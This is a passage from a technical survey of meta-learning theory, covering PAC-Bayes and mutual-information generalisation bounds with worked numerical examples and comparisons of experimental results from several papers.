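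The method pools all Nm examples, regardless of task, and fits one linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients (the LASSO), which sets most of them to zero. If Nm is at least of order k·ln d, the fit very probably leaves out every irrelevant input, and it keeps any relevant input whose average coefficient is large enough. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, k·ln d is about 92, so up to a constant factor, 92 tasks with one example each are as good as ten tasks with nine or ten. The new task needs only enough data to fit the inputs that remain. If both the pooled data and the new task's data fall well short of these amounts, every method will probably get some of the answer wrong.

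The trade weakens the guarantee when coefficients differ between tasks. The proof then needs a stronger penalty, part of which grows as m² if Nm stays fixed, and the bound on the error in the average coefficients grows with it. In Wang and Honorio's simulations a penalty without this part was sufficient, so the proof may require a larger penalty than the method needs. The method does depend on the common average, however. If a relevant input had positive coefficients in half the tasks and negative coefficients of the same size in the other half, the pooled regression would show no effect.

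### Learning h from k + 2 examples per task

Baxter's condition on m requires enough examples per task for the training loss to be a reliable guide to the true loss. In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) prove that a meta-learner can find a good h with far fewer examples per task. In their main case, h is a linear map from d dimensions to k, and f is a half-space, which labels points by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. They assume that some h in the family allows a perfect f for every task. Unlike Tripuraneni and colleagues, they need neither a diversity condition nor a common input distribution.

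With k + 1 examples per task, learning h is impossible in general. In the plane (k = 2), a straight line can separate three points with any labels, unless all three lie on one line. The same holds for k + 1 points in k dimensions. Good and useless feature maps therefore all reach a meta-training loss of zero and cannot be told apart from the data.

A line cannot always separate four points, however. For example, no line separates the corners of a square whose labels alternate. Such inseparable data sets sometimes occur under a wrong h but never under the right one, because the right h gives every task a perfect boundary. The meta-learner can therefore count, for each candidate h, the tasks whose k + 2 examples no half-space can separate, and pick the h with the lowest count. This test doesn't need larger data sets, because any inseparable set in k dimensions contains an inseparable subset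 of at most k + 2 points.

The simplest version has one feature and needs two examples per task. Suppose that all readers of a newspaper rank articles by the same score b·x, where x describes the article and b is an unknown vector, but each reader has a personal cut-off above which an article is interesting. A reader who likes article x₁ and dislikes article x₂ reveals that b·(x₁ − x₂) > 0. (One who likes or dislikes both reveals nothing.) Each informative reader therefore provides one labelled example in a linear classification problem with d unknowns. Two articles give almost no information about where that reader's cut-off lies, but we don't need the cut-off to learn b.

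To show that a score which rarely misorders a pair is a good score, Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that if the best cut-off for a reader is wrong on a fraction ε of articles, a random pair from that reader is in the wrong order with probability at least ε². With a 10 per cent error, at least one pair in a hundred is therefore misordered. This bound leads to a requirement of order d·ln(1/ε)/ε² tasks.

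For general k, they imagine drawing a much larger data set from a task on which h does badly. It is probably inseparable, so it contains k + 2 inseparable points, and a random choice of k + 2 points will occasionally hit exactly those. "Occasionally" is rare enough to make the number of tasks grow very fast:

N = dk² · O(ln(1/ε)/ε)^(k+2)

For d = 100, k = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is 4 million tasks of four examples each, even before the constant and the logarithm.

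A line fitted to four points may do badly on fresh ones, so the within-task gap on the training tasks can stay large however many tasks there are. The meta-learner still succeeds because it needs only the environment-level step, which requires the share of inseparable data sets among its N tasks to be close to the share in the whole environment. It does not need an accurate predictor for any particular task. A two-step bound that requires a small within-task gap, as Baxter's does, does not cover this case.

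The saving applies only to the training tasks. To find a good f for a new task, the base learner still needs about k/ε² examples, or 200 for k = 2 and ε = 0.1. Four examples per task are also too few to solve the N observed tasks themselves. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that solving them requires a total Nm of order dk + kN when N exceeds k. Dividing by N gives Baxter's k + p/N per task, with p = dk. For N up to k, sharing brings no saving, and the total grows as N(d + 1), as it would if each task were learned separately.

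When no h is perfect, label noise makes some data sets inseparable even under the best map, so counting inseparable data sets makes little sense. With about k/ε² examples per task, the meta-learner can instead compare maps by the lowest training losses they allow. The number of tasks then falls to order dk²/ε⁴, up to logarithms, and the bound no longer requires a perfect h. If the meta-learner does not have to output an h, order d tasks are enough, because it can store all N data sets and train from scratch on N + 1 tasks whenever a new task arrives.

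### What the choice of output could add

None of these bounds depends on how the meta-learner searches H or on which h it finds. If we add a million weights to a feature network and training leaves them at their starting values, the meta-learner outputs the same function as before and both gaps are unchanged, but the number of tasks that Baxter's theorem requires rises in proportion to p. Baxter mentions in a footnote that a learner may not use the full power of its hypothesis space, for example because it stops training early, but does not pursue the point. Maurer and colleagues can measure the complexity of H on the inputs that the learner saw, which adapts the bound to the data, but they still take the worst case over every h.

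Training from a fixed start may reach only a small part of H, which may partly explain why 400 characters were enough for a network with several hundred thousand parameters.

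## A learned prior: PAC-Bayes bounds at two levels

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") also hold for every possible output at once, but the penalty depends on the output. The learner outputs a probability distribution Q over models, called the posterior, and draws a model W from Q for each prediction. The penalty grows with KL(Q‖P), the divergence from the posterior to a prior P that we fix before seeing any data.

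Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, start from a single-task bound by David McAllester. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

true loss of Q ≤ training loss of Q + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)] / (2(m − 1)))

In a neural network, P and Q usually give each weight its own normal distribution. If all these distributions have variance σ², KL(Q‖P) is the squared distance between the means of P and Q, divided by 2σ². This is the penalty used in biased regularisation, with the prior's mean as the centre. Weights whose distribution does not change in training add nothing to the penalty. A million unused weights would therefore leave it unchanged, although they would greatly raise the number of tasks that Baxter's theorem requires.

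The proof has two parts. Let Δ be the generalisation gap of a single fixed model. The expected value of exp(2(m − 1)Δ²) is at most m. Since P does not depend on the data, the same limit holds when we average over models drawn from P, and by Markov's inequality this average exceeds m/δ with probability at most δ. The second part moves from P to Q. For any quantity g,

average of g under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^g under P)

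Setting g = 2(m − 1)Δ² limits the average squared gap under Q, and the square root of that limit is the penalty.

If we could choose P after seeing the data, we could set P = Q. The divergence would be zero and every learner would seem to have a small gap, however badly it overfitted. But a prior fixed in ignorance is expensive. For the thousand candidate models of the first example, a uniform prior gives a divergence of 6.9 nats for any single choice. A prior with half its weight on the chosen model gives 0.7 nats. With m = 10 and δ = 0.05, the penalty falls from 0.82 to 0.58. (The prior that minimises the expected divergence is the average posterior, which turns that divergence into the mutual information I(W;Z) of the average-case bounds.)

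### A prior over priors

A prior can validly be learned from other tasks, because their data are independent of the new task's data. Once the new task's m examples arrive, the single-task bound applies to it. The difficulty arises before that, when the meta-learner uses data from the N observed tasks to compare priors and choose one, so the prior is no longer fixed in advance for those tasks.

*A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013) solved this by treating the prior as random. Let U be the list of numbers that specify a prior, such as the mean and variance of every weight, and let P_U be that prior. Before seeing any data, we fix a hyper-prior Π₀, a distribution over U. After seeing the N data sets, the meta-learner outputs another distribution over U, the hyper-posterior Π. For a new task, we draw U from Π, and the base learner turns P_U and the task's m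 examples into a posterior.

Amit and Meir then apply McAllester's bound N + 1 times.

Each of the first N applications uses one observed task, and the "model" is a pair (U, W). The prior over pairs, which does not depend on data, draws U from Π₀ and then W from P_U. The posterior over pairs draws U from Π and then W from Q_i, the posterior for task i. The divergence between the two is K_env + K_i, where K_env = KL(Π‖Π₀) and K_i is the average of KL(Q_i‖P_U) over U drawn from Π.

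In the last application, the data points are the N tasks, each with its data set, and the "model" is U. The loss of U on a task is the base learner's true loss on that task when it uses the prior P_U. The divergence is K_env alone.

A union bound joins the pieces, since the probability that at least one statement fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. Amit and Meir allow each of the N task statements to fail with probability δ/(2N) and the last statement with probability δ/2, which adds up to δ. Averaging over tasks and adding the last statement gives

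new-task loss ≤ meta-training loss + within-task penalty + environment-level penalty

- within-task penalty = average over i of √([K_env + K_i + ln(2Nm/δ)] / (2(m − 1)))
- environment-level penalty = √([K_env + ln(2N/δ)] / (2(N − 1)))

This two-step bound takes the opposite route to Hellström and Durisi's, because its auxiliary loss is the test loss on observed tasks. Here U depends on the observed task's examples, so K_env also appears in the within-task penalty. Every term is computable because each K_i concerns an observed task, whereas the other route would involve the divergence on an unseen task.

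The environment-level penalty is large when tasks are few, even if the meta-learner ignores its data and K_env is zero. With δ = 0.1, the penalty is at least 0.76 for five tasks, 0.54 for ten and 0.20 for a hundred, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 460 tasks. The actual gap can be much smaller than the penalty. With ten coins and this auxiliary loss, the coin predictor's environment-level gap averaged about −0.0001.

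### Linear penalties, square roots and a single root

Write K_task for the average of the K_i. Apart from smaller terms, the penalty in Pentina and Lampert's bound is

K_env·(1/√N + 1/(N√m)) + K_task/√m

They treat all Nm examples as one sample in the within-task step, so K_env contributes less to that step as N grows. Amit and Meir handle each task separately, which loses this advantage, but their within-task term grows with the square root of K_task instead of linearly. If K_task is 1,000 nats and m is 60,000, the linear term K_task/√m is 4.1, while √(K_task/(2m)) is 0.09.

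Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, keep the linear form but replace √N and √m with adjustable constants λ and β. For losses between 0 and 1, the penalty is

K_env·(1/λ + 1/(Nβ)) + K_task/β + λ/(8N) + β/(8m) + ln(1/δ)/√N

With the same 1,000 nats, the two terms K_task/β + β/(8m) add up to 4.1 for β = √m, 0.14 for β = m and 0.09 for the best β, about 22,000. So the linear form can match the square root, but only if someone guesses a good β before seeing the data. With β = m, β/(8m) stays at 1/8 however large m becomes. Rothfuss and colleagues also extend the bound to some unbounded losses, which are used in regression and probabilistic models.

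In *A General framework for PAC-Bayes Bounds for Meta-Learning*, Rezazadeh (2022) derives these variants from one theorem. The theorem takes two convex functions, one to compare the new-task loss with the auxiliary loss and one to compare the auxiliary loss with the meta-training loss. Using squared differences for these functions leads to Amit and Meir's form, and using plain differences leads to PACOH's.

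The theorem also gives a new bound. Let a be the new-task loss, b the auxiliary loss and c the meta-training loss. For any positive s and t,

(st/(s + t))·(a − c)² ≤ s(a − b)² + t(b − c)²

The auxiliary loss b disappears from the left-hand side, so one square root covers the total gap:

|total gap| ≤ √([1/(N − 1) + 1/(2(m − 1))] · [2K_env + K_task + ln(m√N/δ)])

The drawback is that the factor 1/(N − 1) now multiplies K_task as well. With five tasks and K_task = 1,000, the bound stays above 15 even with unlimited examples.

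The table gives the total penalty for N = 100, K_env = 5, K_task = 10 and δ = 0.1. In practice the divergences would change with m, but holding them fixed makes the formulas easier to compare.

| Bound | m = 100 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentina and Lampert | 1.83 | 4.04 |
| Amit and Meir | 0.62 | 1.43 |
| Rothfuss and colleagues, λ = N and β = m | 0.63 | 1.54 |
| Rezazadeh | 0.67 | 1.33 |

A loss between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1, so with ten examples per task none of the four gives any information.

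### Good test errors from an empty guarantee

Since the bound holds for every hyper-posterior, a meta-learner can use its right-hand side as a training objective. Amit and Meir did this with neural networks, using gradient descent to adjust the prior and all the task posteriors together. They built two environments from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the ten labels in the first environment and swaps 200 pairs of pixel positions in the second. Each training task had m = 60,000 examples and each new task had 2,000, so this was not few-shot learning. The table shows the average test error (%) on 20 new tasks.

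| Method | Shuffled labels, N = 5 | Swapped pixels, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch (better of two versions) | 2.27 | 7.65 |
| MAML | 1.16 | 3.77 |
| Amit and Meir's bound | 0.91 | 3.40 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian objective | 0.85 | 3.52 |
| Pentina and Lampert's bound | 82.8 | 74.9 |

The learned priors reflect how the tasks differ. For shuffled labels, the prior has low variance in the lower layers and high variance in the output layer, so on a new task the network keeps its image features and relearns the labels. For swapped pixels, the pattern is reversed. The prior acts as a soft shared representation, with the data determining how far each layer can move from it. Learning a useful prior takes several tasks, however. With only one or two training tasks, new shuffled-label tasks were harder to learn with the prior than from scratch.

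The linear bound fails as an objective because its penalty far outweighs the training loss. At K_task = 1,000 and m = 60,000, an extra nat of KL divergence adds about 90 times as much to the penalty as it does in the square-root bound.

Amit and Meir do not report a value for their bound, but their settings show that it was above 1. Π₀ and Π are normal distributions with standard deviations of 2,000 and 0.001. By their formula, K_env is then at least ln(2,000/0.001) − ½, or 14 nats, which makes the environment-level penalty at least 1.53 with five tasks and 1.04 with ten. The true value is far higher, because the formula counts these 14 nats only once, when they should be counted once for each of the prior's tens of thousands of parameters.

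The theorem would not cover the experiment in any case. It assumes that new tasks have as many examples as training tasks typically do, and that predictions use randomly drawn weights, while the experiment used the posterior means. The good results therefore come from the objective's effect as a regulariser rather than from the theorem's guarantee. The Bayesian objective, which has similar penalties but no such guarantee, did about as well.

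Later comparisons disagree about which bound makes the best objective. With N = 5 and m = 8,000, Rezazadeh reports an error on shuffled labels of 3.1 per cent for the single-root bound and 7.95 per cent for Amit and Meir's. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, repeated the comparison with N = 10, m = 600 and 100 examples per new task. The single-root bound gave an error of 90.1 per cent, no better than guessing among ten digits, and Amit and Meir's gave 13.7 per cent. Test errors are therefore poor evidence of which bound is tighter.

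Rothfuss and colleagues ran a few-shot test on Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets. They used 30 training tasks, each with five examples of each of five characters, so m = 25. Their method classified 88.5 per cent of new images correctly, against 79.5 per cent for a similar Bayesian network without meta-learning. Amit and Meir's method reached 70.0 per cent and MAML 69.3 per cent, so both did worse than the network without meta-learning.

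They also compared errors on fresh examples of the training tasks with errors on new tasks, in two artificial regression environments. The difference between the two errors is the environment-level gap for this approach. A method that chose its prior without a hyper-prior had a clear gap when there were fewer than about 100 tasks, while PACOH had almost none.

### When learning the prior costs only 1/N

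PACOH takes its name from "PAC-optimal hyper-posterior", and it depends on a particular base learner. The Gibbs posterior weights each model by its prior probability times exp(−β × training loss). Among all posteriors, it minimises the training loss plus KL(Q‖P_U)/β, and the minimum is

score of U = −(1/β) · ln(average under P_U of exp(−β × training loss))

Suppose two models have training losses of 0 and 0.5, and β = 10. A prior that gives the better model a weight of 0.9 scores 0.010, one that gives it 0.5 scores 0.069, and one that gives it 0.1 scores 0.224. The meta-learner can therefore evaluate a prior without first fitting a posterior to every task. The best hyper-posterior also has an explicit formula, which multiplies Π₀ by a factor that falls exponentially with the prior's total score. For neural networks, Rothfuss and colleagues have to approximate both the score and the hyper-posterior.

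*Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) uses the same score to show that learning the prior can add an error of only order 1/N. Bounds of this order usually require Bernstein's condition, under which the average squared difference between a candidate's loss and the best candidate's loss is at most a constant times the average difference. *Learning to Infer* assumed something similar. Riou and colleagues prove that the condition always holds for priors if the loss is bounded and the base learner uses exact Gibbs posteriors, even when it fails within the tasks.

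Settings A and B from the first section, which had the same average loss but did well on different tasks, show what the condition rules out. Suppose A and B are now priors over the two models above, each of which is the better model on half of the tasks. A gives the first model a weight of 0.9, and B gives the second model a weight of 0.9. Both priors have an average score of 0.117, but an equal mixture of them scores 0.069 on every task, so neither A nor B is the best prior.

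The same holds in general. The score is minus a logarithm, which is convex, so a mixture of two priors scores better than the average of their scores, and the advantage grows with the square of the difference between their scores. No mixture can beat the best prior on average. Any prior that is nearly as good must therefore score nearly the same as the best one on most tasks, so chance has little effect on how the two compare.

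Suppose there are 1,000 models, but only two are ever the best for a task. Ignoring constants, and assuming Bernstein's condition within tasks, the excess loss when each task is learned alone is of order ln(1,000)/m, or 0.69 for m = 10. With a learned prior, it is of order ln(2)/m + 15.8/N. For m = 10 and N = 1,000 tasks, this is 0.085, of which only 0.016 comes from learning the prior. If every model is the best for some task, there is nothing to share, and learning the prior adds excess loss of order 1,000/N. Without Bernstein's condition within tasks, the term that depends on m shrinks only as 1/√m, but the term from learning the prior is still of order 1/N.

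This result bounds the average excess loss on a new task, not the gap, and it does not hold with high probability for a single run. Its auxiliary loss also differs because the score is a training loss with a penalty, and the meta-level step compares scores on observed tasks with scores on a new one. Riou and colleagues leave open when a simpler approximation can replace the exact Gibbs posterior. The networks in the MNIST experiment use such an approximation, with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

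### Learning the algorithm instead of the prior

Amit and Meir's method uses the prior's mean as the starting point for training on a new task, and the prior's divergence from the posterior as the regulariser. There is no obvious reason why one distribution should be best for both purposes. Many meta-learners learn a feature map, a step size or a network that outputs another network's weights instead of a prior.

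Zakerinia and colleagues let the meta-learner choose among arbitrary learning algorithms, each of which turns a data set into a posterior over models. The meta-learner outputs a distribution over algorithms, and K_alg is its divergence from a distribution fixed in advance. The two penalties are

- environment-level penalty = √([K_alg + ln(4√N/δ)] / (2N))
- within-task penalty = √([K_alg + K_prior + N·K_task + ln(8Nm/δ) + 1] / (2Nm))

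Measuring K_task still requires a prior, which the meta-learner may choose after seeing the data, adding a penalty of K_prior. Because this prior is used only to calculate the bound and a new task need not use it, K_prior does not enter the environment-level penalty and is spread over all Nm examples. The auxiliary loss is again the test loss on observed tasks.

If the algorithms differ only in their prior, the new bound covers the same case as the four bounds in the earlier table. With the same values as in that table, its penalty is 0.46 for m = 100 and 0.95 for m = 10, lower than that of any of the four. The new bound no longer counts the logarithmic terms and the term for choosing the prior in full for each task.

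In their MNIST experiment, Zakerinia and colleagues learned the starting point and the regulariser separately. The error on shuffled labels fell from 13.7 to 7.9 per cent with the same amount of computation. The error on swapped pixels stayed at 9.9 per cent because the two learned distributions were almost identical.

They also calculated the bound in a small few-shot problem, with linear classifiers in two dimensions and m = 5. The correct classifiers vary from task to task around a common centre. The bound is below 1 from N = 10 onwards, whereas five earlier bounds, including the four in the table, are still above 1 for N < 20. But guessing between two classes gives a loss of 0.5, so a bound just below 1 doesn't show that the learner does better than guessing. At δ = 0.1 and N = 10, the environment-level penalty alone is at least 0.49.

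### Tasks with different numbers of examples

Real tasks rarely have equal amounts of data. If task i has m_i examples, we can reasonably average the losses either by counting every task equally or by weighting each task by m_i. Suppose a company trains a model for each of two customers, one with 900 examples and a loss of 0.02, the other with 100 examples and a loss of 0.30. The average over tasks is 0.16 and the average over examples is 0.048. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, point out that the average over tasks suits a company that wants every customer to be satisfied. The average over examples suits one that wants as few mistakes as possible, if customers with more past data will also make more future requests.

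With equal sample sizes the two averages agree. With unequal sizes they need different proofs, at least for fast rates, which means penalties that shrink as 1/m rather than 1/√m when the training loss is small. Fast-rate bounds replace the difference between two losses with kl(q|p), the KL divergence from a coin with heads probability q to one with heads probability p. For a single task,

kl(training loss | true loss) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)] / m

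If the training loss is zero, the numerator is 10 and m is 1,000, then the true loss is at most 0.01, compared with 0.07 under the ordinary square-root bound. With a training loss of 0.3, the two bounds are almost the same.

In the average over examples, every example has the same weight, so the usual proof still works. The bound has the same form, with the total number of examples in place of m. In the average over tasks, an example from a small task has more weight than one from a large task, and the usual proof gives a rate that depends on the smallest task. Zakerinia and Lampert therefore keep a separate term for each task:

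sum over i of m_i · kl(training loss i | true loss i) ≤ K_env + N·K_task + ln(1/δ) + sum over i of ln(2√m_i)

A computer then searches for the largest average true loss that satisfies this inequality. If only one task gains examples, the bound on that task's loss still improves at the fast rate.

Suppose 99 tasks have 1,000 examples each and one has ten, all training losses are zero, and the right-hand side is 500 nats. Using the smallest task's size for every task limits the average loss over tasks to 0.39. The ordinary square-root rate gives 0.07, and the new bound gives 0.014. In the new bound's worst case, the ten-example task has a loss of 0.99, which adds only 0.01 to the average. The average loss over examples, rather than tasks, is at most 0.005.

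The improvement is smaller on real images. Zakerinia and Lampert split CIFAR-10 into tasks of unequal size with three classes each, and adapted a pretrained network to them. For the average over tasks, the new bounds together give 0.270, compared with 0.307 for the bound at the ordinary rate and 0.347 for the bound that uses the smallest task's size. On CIFAR-100, where training errors are larger, the new and ordinary bounds are nearly the same, at 0.591 and 0.595. All these values bound the loss on observed tasks only, so they cover the within-task gap but not the environment-level gap.

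A second theorem adds the environment-level step. When tasks have equal sizes and losses are small, its penalty is of order 1/m + 1/N. In the version that weights by examples, a new task with m examples has weight m/m_max, where m_max is the largest possible sample size. If tasks have on average a tenth of the maximum number of examples, a learner that is always wrong has a weighted loss of 0.1, so a bound is informative only if it is below 0.1, rather than below 1.

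## Mutual information bounds for any meta-learner

If we only need to bound the average gap over repeated experiments, we can use the learner's average posterior as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound. The KL divergence then becomes mutual information, and the resulting bounds hold for any base learner and any meta-learner.

### Real pairs and independent pairs

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) proved the first section's single-task bound, √(2σ² · I(W;Z)/m), by comparing pairs (W, Z) in which W is learned from Z with pairs in which W and Z are independent.

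Let W be a model trained on a data set Z of m examples, and let Z′ be a second data set drawn independently from the same task. The average loss of W on Z is its training loss, and its expected loss on Z′ is its true loss. The expected generalisation gap is therefore the expected loss on independent pairs (W, Z′) minus the expected loss on real pairs (W, Z). The mutual information I(W;Z) is the KL divergence from the distribution of real pairs to that of independent pairs, so if it is small, the two expected losses cannot differ much.

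To make this precise, let Δ be the true loss of a model minus its average loss on a data set. Over independent pairs, Δ has mean zero. It is also σ²/m-sub-Gaussian, because it averages m independent terms. Over real pairs, the mean of Δ is the gap. The PAC-Bayes proof limited the average of a quantity g under Q by KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under P. Take the real pairs as Q, the independent pairs as P, and g = tΔ for some t > 0. Then

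t · (average gap) ≤ I(W;Z) + t²σ²/(2m)

Dividing by t and choosing the best t gives the bound, and the same steps with −t bound the gap from below. For the thousand useless models with ten examples, the best t is 23.5. Each of the two terms is then about 0.29, and they sum to the 0.59 from the first section.

Xu and Raginsky also bound the average absolute gap by replacing I(W;Z) with I(W;Z) + ln 2, so cancellation between positive and negative gaps in different runs matters little here. A guarantee for a single run needs many more examples, because their high-probability bound divides the information by the allowed failure probability. To keep the gap for the thousand models below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability, their bound requires about 28,000 examples, whereas the bound that covers all thousand models at once requires about 500.

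### One bound for each gap

Jose and Simeone apply this argument twice. Their auxiliary loss is the training loss on a new task.

For the environment-level gap, the setting U takes the place of the model, and whole data sets take the place of examples. The loss of a setting u on a data set Z is r(u, Z), the training loss that the base learner reaches. The N data sets are independent draws, so if r(u, Z) is σ²-sub-Gaussian for every u,

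|environment-level gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(U; all data)/N)

For the within-task gap, fix a new task whose loss is δ²-sub-Gaussian. The single-task bound applies to the model W and the task's m examples. Averaging over tasks and adding the environment-level part gives

|total gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(U; all data)/N) + average over tasks of √(2δ² · I(W; task data)/m)

The first information term measures how much U reveals about the N data sets, both which tasks they came from and which examples they contain. It is large if a different collection of tasks would have led to a clearly different setting.

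The second term measures how much W reveals about the new task's examples to someone who already knows the task's distribution. If every picture of Mary shows brown hair, a model that relies on brown hair reveals nothing new about the sample, but a model that relies on the background of one particular picture reveals something about it. In biased regularisation, a strong penalty keeps W close to U and so reduces this term.

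If both information terms stay bounded, the total gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N + 1/√m. Jose and Simeone stress that their bounds apply to any learner and are generally no tighter than bounds derived for a specific learner, such as linear regression with a learned centre.

### Why splitting removes the second term

Under split training, fix U and the support set of a new task. The query examples are then fresh draws that had no influence on W, so their average loss has exactly the true loss of W as its expected value. This holds for every U and every support set, and therefore also on average. The within-task gap is zero, and the bound becomes

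|total gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(U; all data)/N)

"All data" still includes the support and query sets of the N observed tasks, since the meta-learner uses both to choose U. The constant σ² now refers to the query score of a whole task.

The support set's size does not appear in this formula. A smaller support set can make W much worse, but the query score rises too, so the gap does not necessarily grow.

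### One data set at a time

Both versions can fail completely for a simple kind of learner. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that the mutual information is infinite if the output is a deterministic function of the data and both are continuous. For example, if U is the exact average of N continuous measurements, every real pair of data and output satisfies "U equals the average", but an independent pair does so with probability zero. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then infinite by definition. The coin predictor avoids this problem only because coin tosses are discrete.

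Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, addressed the problem for single tasks by measuring the information about each example separately. Jose and Simeone do the same with whole data sets. If Z_i is the data set of task i, their bound for split training is

|total gap| ≤ average over i of √(2σ² · I(U; Z_i))

For joint training, they add the average over tasks and examples of √(2δ² · I(W; one example)).

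This works because the meta-training loss is an average of N terms, each of which depends on U and only one data set. Dependence that appears only when several data sets are combined cannot affect it. Suppose there are two tasks, each data set contains a random bit, and U records whether the two bits agree. Then U has ln 2 nats of mutual information with the two data sets together but none with either one alone. The environment-level gap and the per-task bound are both zero.

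The per-task version is never looser if r(u, Z) is σ²-sub-Gaussian for every u. The total information is a sum in which the i-th term is the information that U carries about Z_i, given the earlier data sets. As the data sets are independent, knowing the earlier ones can only increase this information, so

I(U; all data) ≥ I(U; Z₁) + … + I(U; Z_N)

Averaging the N square roots then gives at most the square root of the average.

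A version of the coin predictor with normally distributed data shows the difference. The variance is still V = 0.04 between tasks and e = 0.21 within them, with m = 5, α = 0.5 and the loss capped at 1. U is again the average of the N task averages.

| N | Environment-level part, all data | Environment-level part, one task at a time | Within-task part, all examples | Within-task part, one example at a time |
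|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.016 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The mutual information between U and a single task's data stays finite because the data of the other N − 1 tasks act as noise in U. With N = 1 there is no such noise, so even the per-task bound is infinite.

The within-task part of the bound, when computed from all of a task's examples together, rises with the number of training tasks N, although the within-task gap itself hardly depends on N. W is a fixed mixture of U and the new task's average, so the randomness of U is the only noise that obscures that average. More training tasks make U less random, so W gives more precise information about the average. Taking examples one at a time largely avoids the problem, because the other four examples also act as noise.

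Adding noise to the learner also keeps the information finite, and Jose and Simeone use this to bound the gap for noisy gradient steps.

### Does low information mean learning nothing?

A meta-learner that ignores its data has an environment-level gap of zero, since its output carries no information about the data. Jose and Simeone note that this does not imply that the meta-learner performs well, because the bounds concern the difference between two losses.

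Xu and Raginsky write the true loss as the training loss plus the gap, and look for a learner that keeps the sum small. Minimising the training loss plus I(W;Z)/β would balance the two, but the mutual information depends on the unknown data distribution. They replace it with the KL divergence from a fixed prior, and the solution is the Gibbs posterior from the previous section. For losses between 0 and 1, its average gap is at most β/(2m).

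Suppose that one of 1,000 models has a true loss of 0.1, the others have a true loss of 0.5, and m = 1,000. With β = 0 and a uniform prior, the learner picks a model at random, so its gap is zero and its true loss is almost 0.5. With β = 118, the gap can be as large as 0.06, but the true loss is at most 0.22. The learner has to use some information from the data to find the good model.

But a meta-learner can learn a lot even when U carries little information about the data. Suppose setting A beats setting B by a fixed margin on three quarters of all tasks and loses by the same margin on the rest. The meta-learner picks the setting that wins on more of its N tasks. With one task, it picks B a quarter of the time, and U carries 0.56 nats about the data. With 11 tasks, it picks B about 3 per cent of the time, and U carries 0.15 nats. With 101 tasks, it almost never picks B, and U carries less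 than a millionth of a nat.

Mutual information measures how much the output depends on the sample. When nearly every collection of 101 tasks leads to the same setting, we learn almost nothing from that setting about which tasks were in the collection.

### Objections to the split-training bound

Chen, Shui and Marchand (2021), in *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning*, note that the split-training bound tends to zero as N grows, even if each task has only one example. They find this implausible because a base learner with one example of a noisy task may make large errors.

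The new-task loss may be large even when the gap is small, but the meta-training loss is then large too. Suppose the coins have μ = 0.3 or 0.7 and each is tossed once. That toss has to serve as the query set, so the base learner has nothing to train on and always predicts U. With 1,000 coins, the gap is 0.0005. The new-task loss is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for a predictor that knows every μ. More coins would shrink the gap further but would not help the base learner tell one kind of coin from the other. The meta-training loss is a reliable estimate of the new-task loss, as the bound correctly implies, even though both losses are rather high.

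Chen, Shui and Marchand also object to the assumption in Jose and Simeone's proof that W is independent of the query set given the support set. They call this unrealistic because the meta-learner uses the query sets to choose U, and U affects W. They are right about observed tasks, but the proof uses the assumption only for a new task, where it holds because that task's query set played no part in choosing U. I(U; all data) already accounts for the influence of the observed query sets on U. The objection would matter if the proof used the test loss on observed tasks as its auxiliary loss.

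The joint-training bound cannot vanish when N is fixed and m grows without limit, although they also argue that it should, because a new task with enough examples does not need help from U. The bound has to cover every base learner, including those that keep using U anyway. For the coins with two heads or two tails, with one observed coin and a base learner that always predicts U, the meta-training loss is zero. The new coin differs from the old one half the time, so the gap is 0.5 for every m.

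Chen, Shui and Marchand's joint-training bound takes the information that U and the fitted models together carry about all the data and divides it by Nm. In this example, that information is ln 2 nats, so with m = 100 the bound is 0.06, well below the true gap of 0.5. Dividing by Nm would be valid if all Nm examples were independent draws, but tosses of the same coin share its μ. Their split-training bound also fails here. It includes only the information that U and the fitted models carry about the query set beyond what the support set provides. One support toss already identifies the coin, so the bound is zero, while the gap is still 0.5.

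Two of their criticisms do hold. The within-task information in Jose and Simeone's bound is an average over unseen tasks, so it is hard to estimate from the observed data. The split-training bound also does not directly show how to divide m examples between support and query sets, because the division affects the bound only through σ² and the information term.

### How different the tasks are

Task similarity affects the bounds so far only indirectly, through the information terms and the sub-Gaussian constants. Differences between new tasks can also cancel in the average gap, as they did for the coins with μ = 0.5 or 0.9. In their paper on task similarity, Jose and Simeone therefore bound the average absolute gap, the measure introduced with those coins.

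Let ε be the average KL divergence from the data set of one random task to that of another. Their bound is

average absolute gap ≤ average over i of √(2σ² · [I(U; Z_i) + ε]) + within-task part

Here the mutual information is conditioned on the training tasks. The proof again compares two kinds of pair, but the second data set now comes from the new task instead of training task i. The divergence between the two kinds therefore also includes the difference between the tasks, which no amount of data can remove. With ε fixed, the bound tends to √(2σ²ε) as N and m grow.

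In the normal example, ε = mV/e, so ε grows with m because more examples make the same two tasks easier to tell apart. With N = 10, the environment-level part is 0.71 at m = 5 and exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, from m = 11 onwards. If the tasks were much more alike, with V = 0.001, it would be 0.20 at m = 5.

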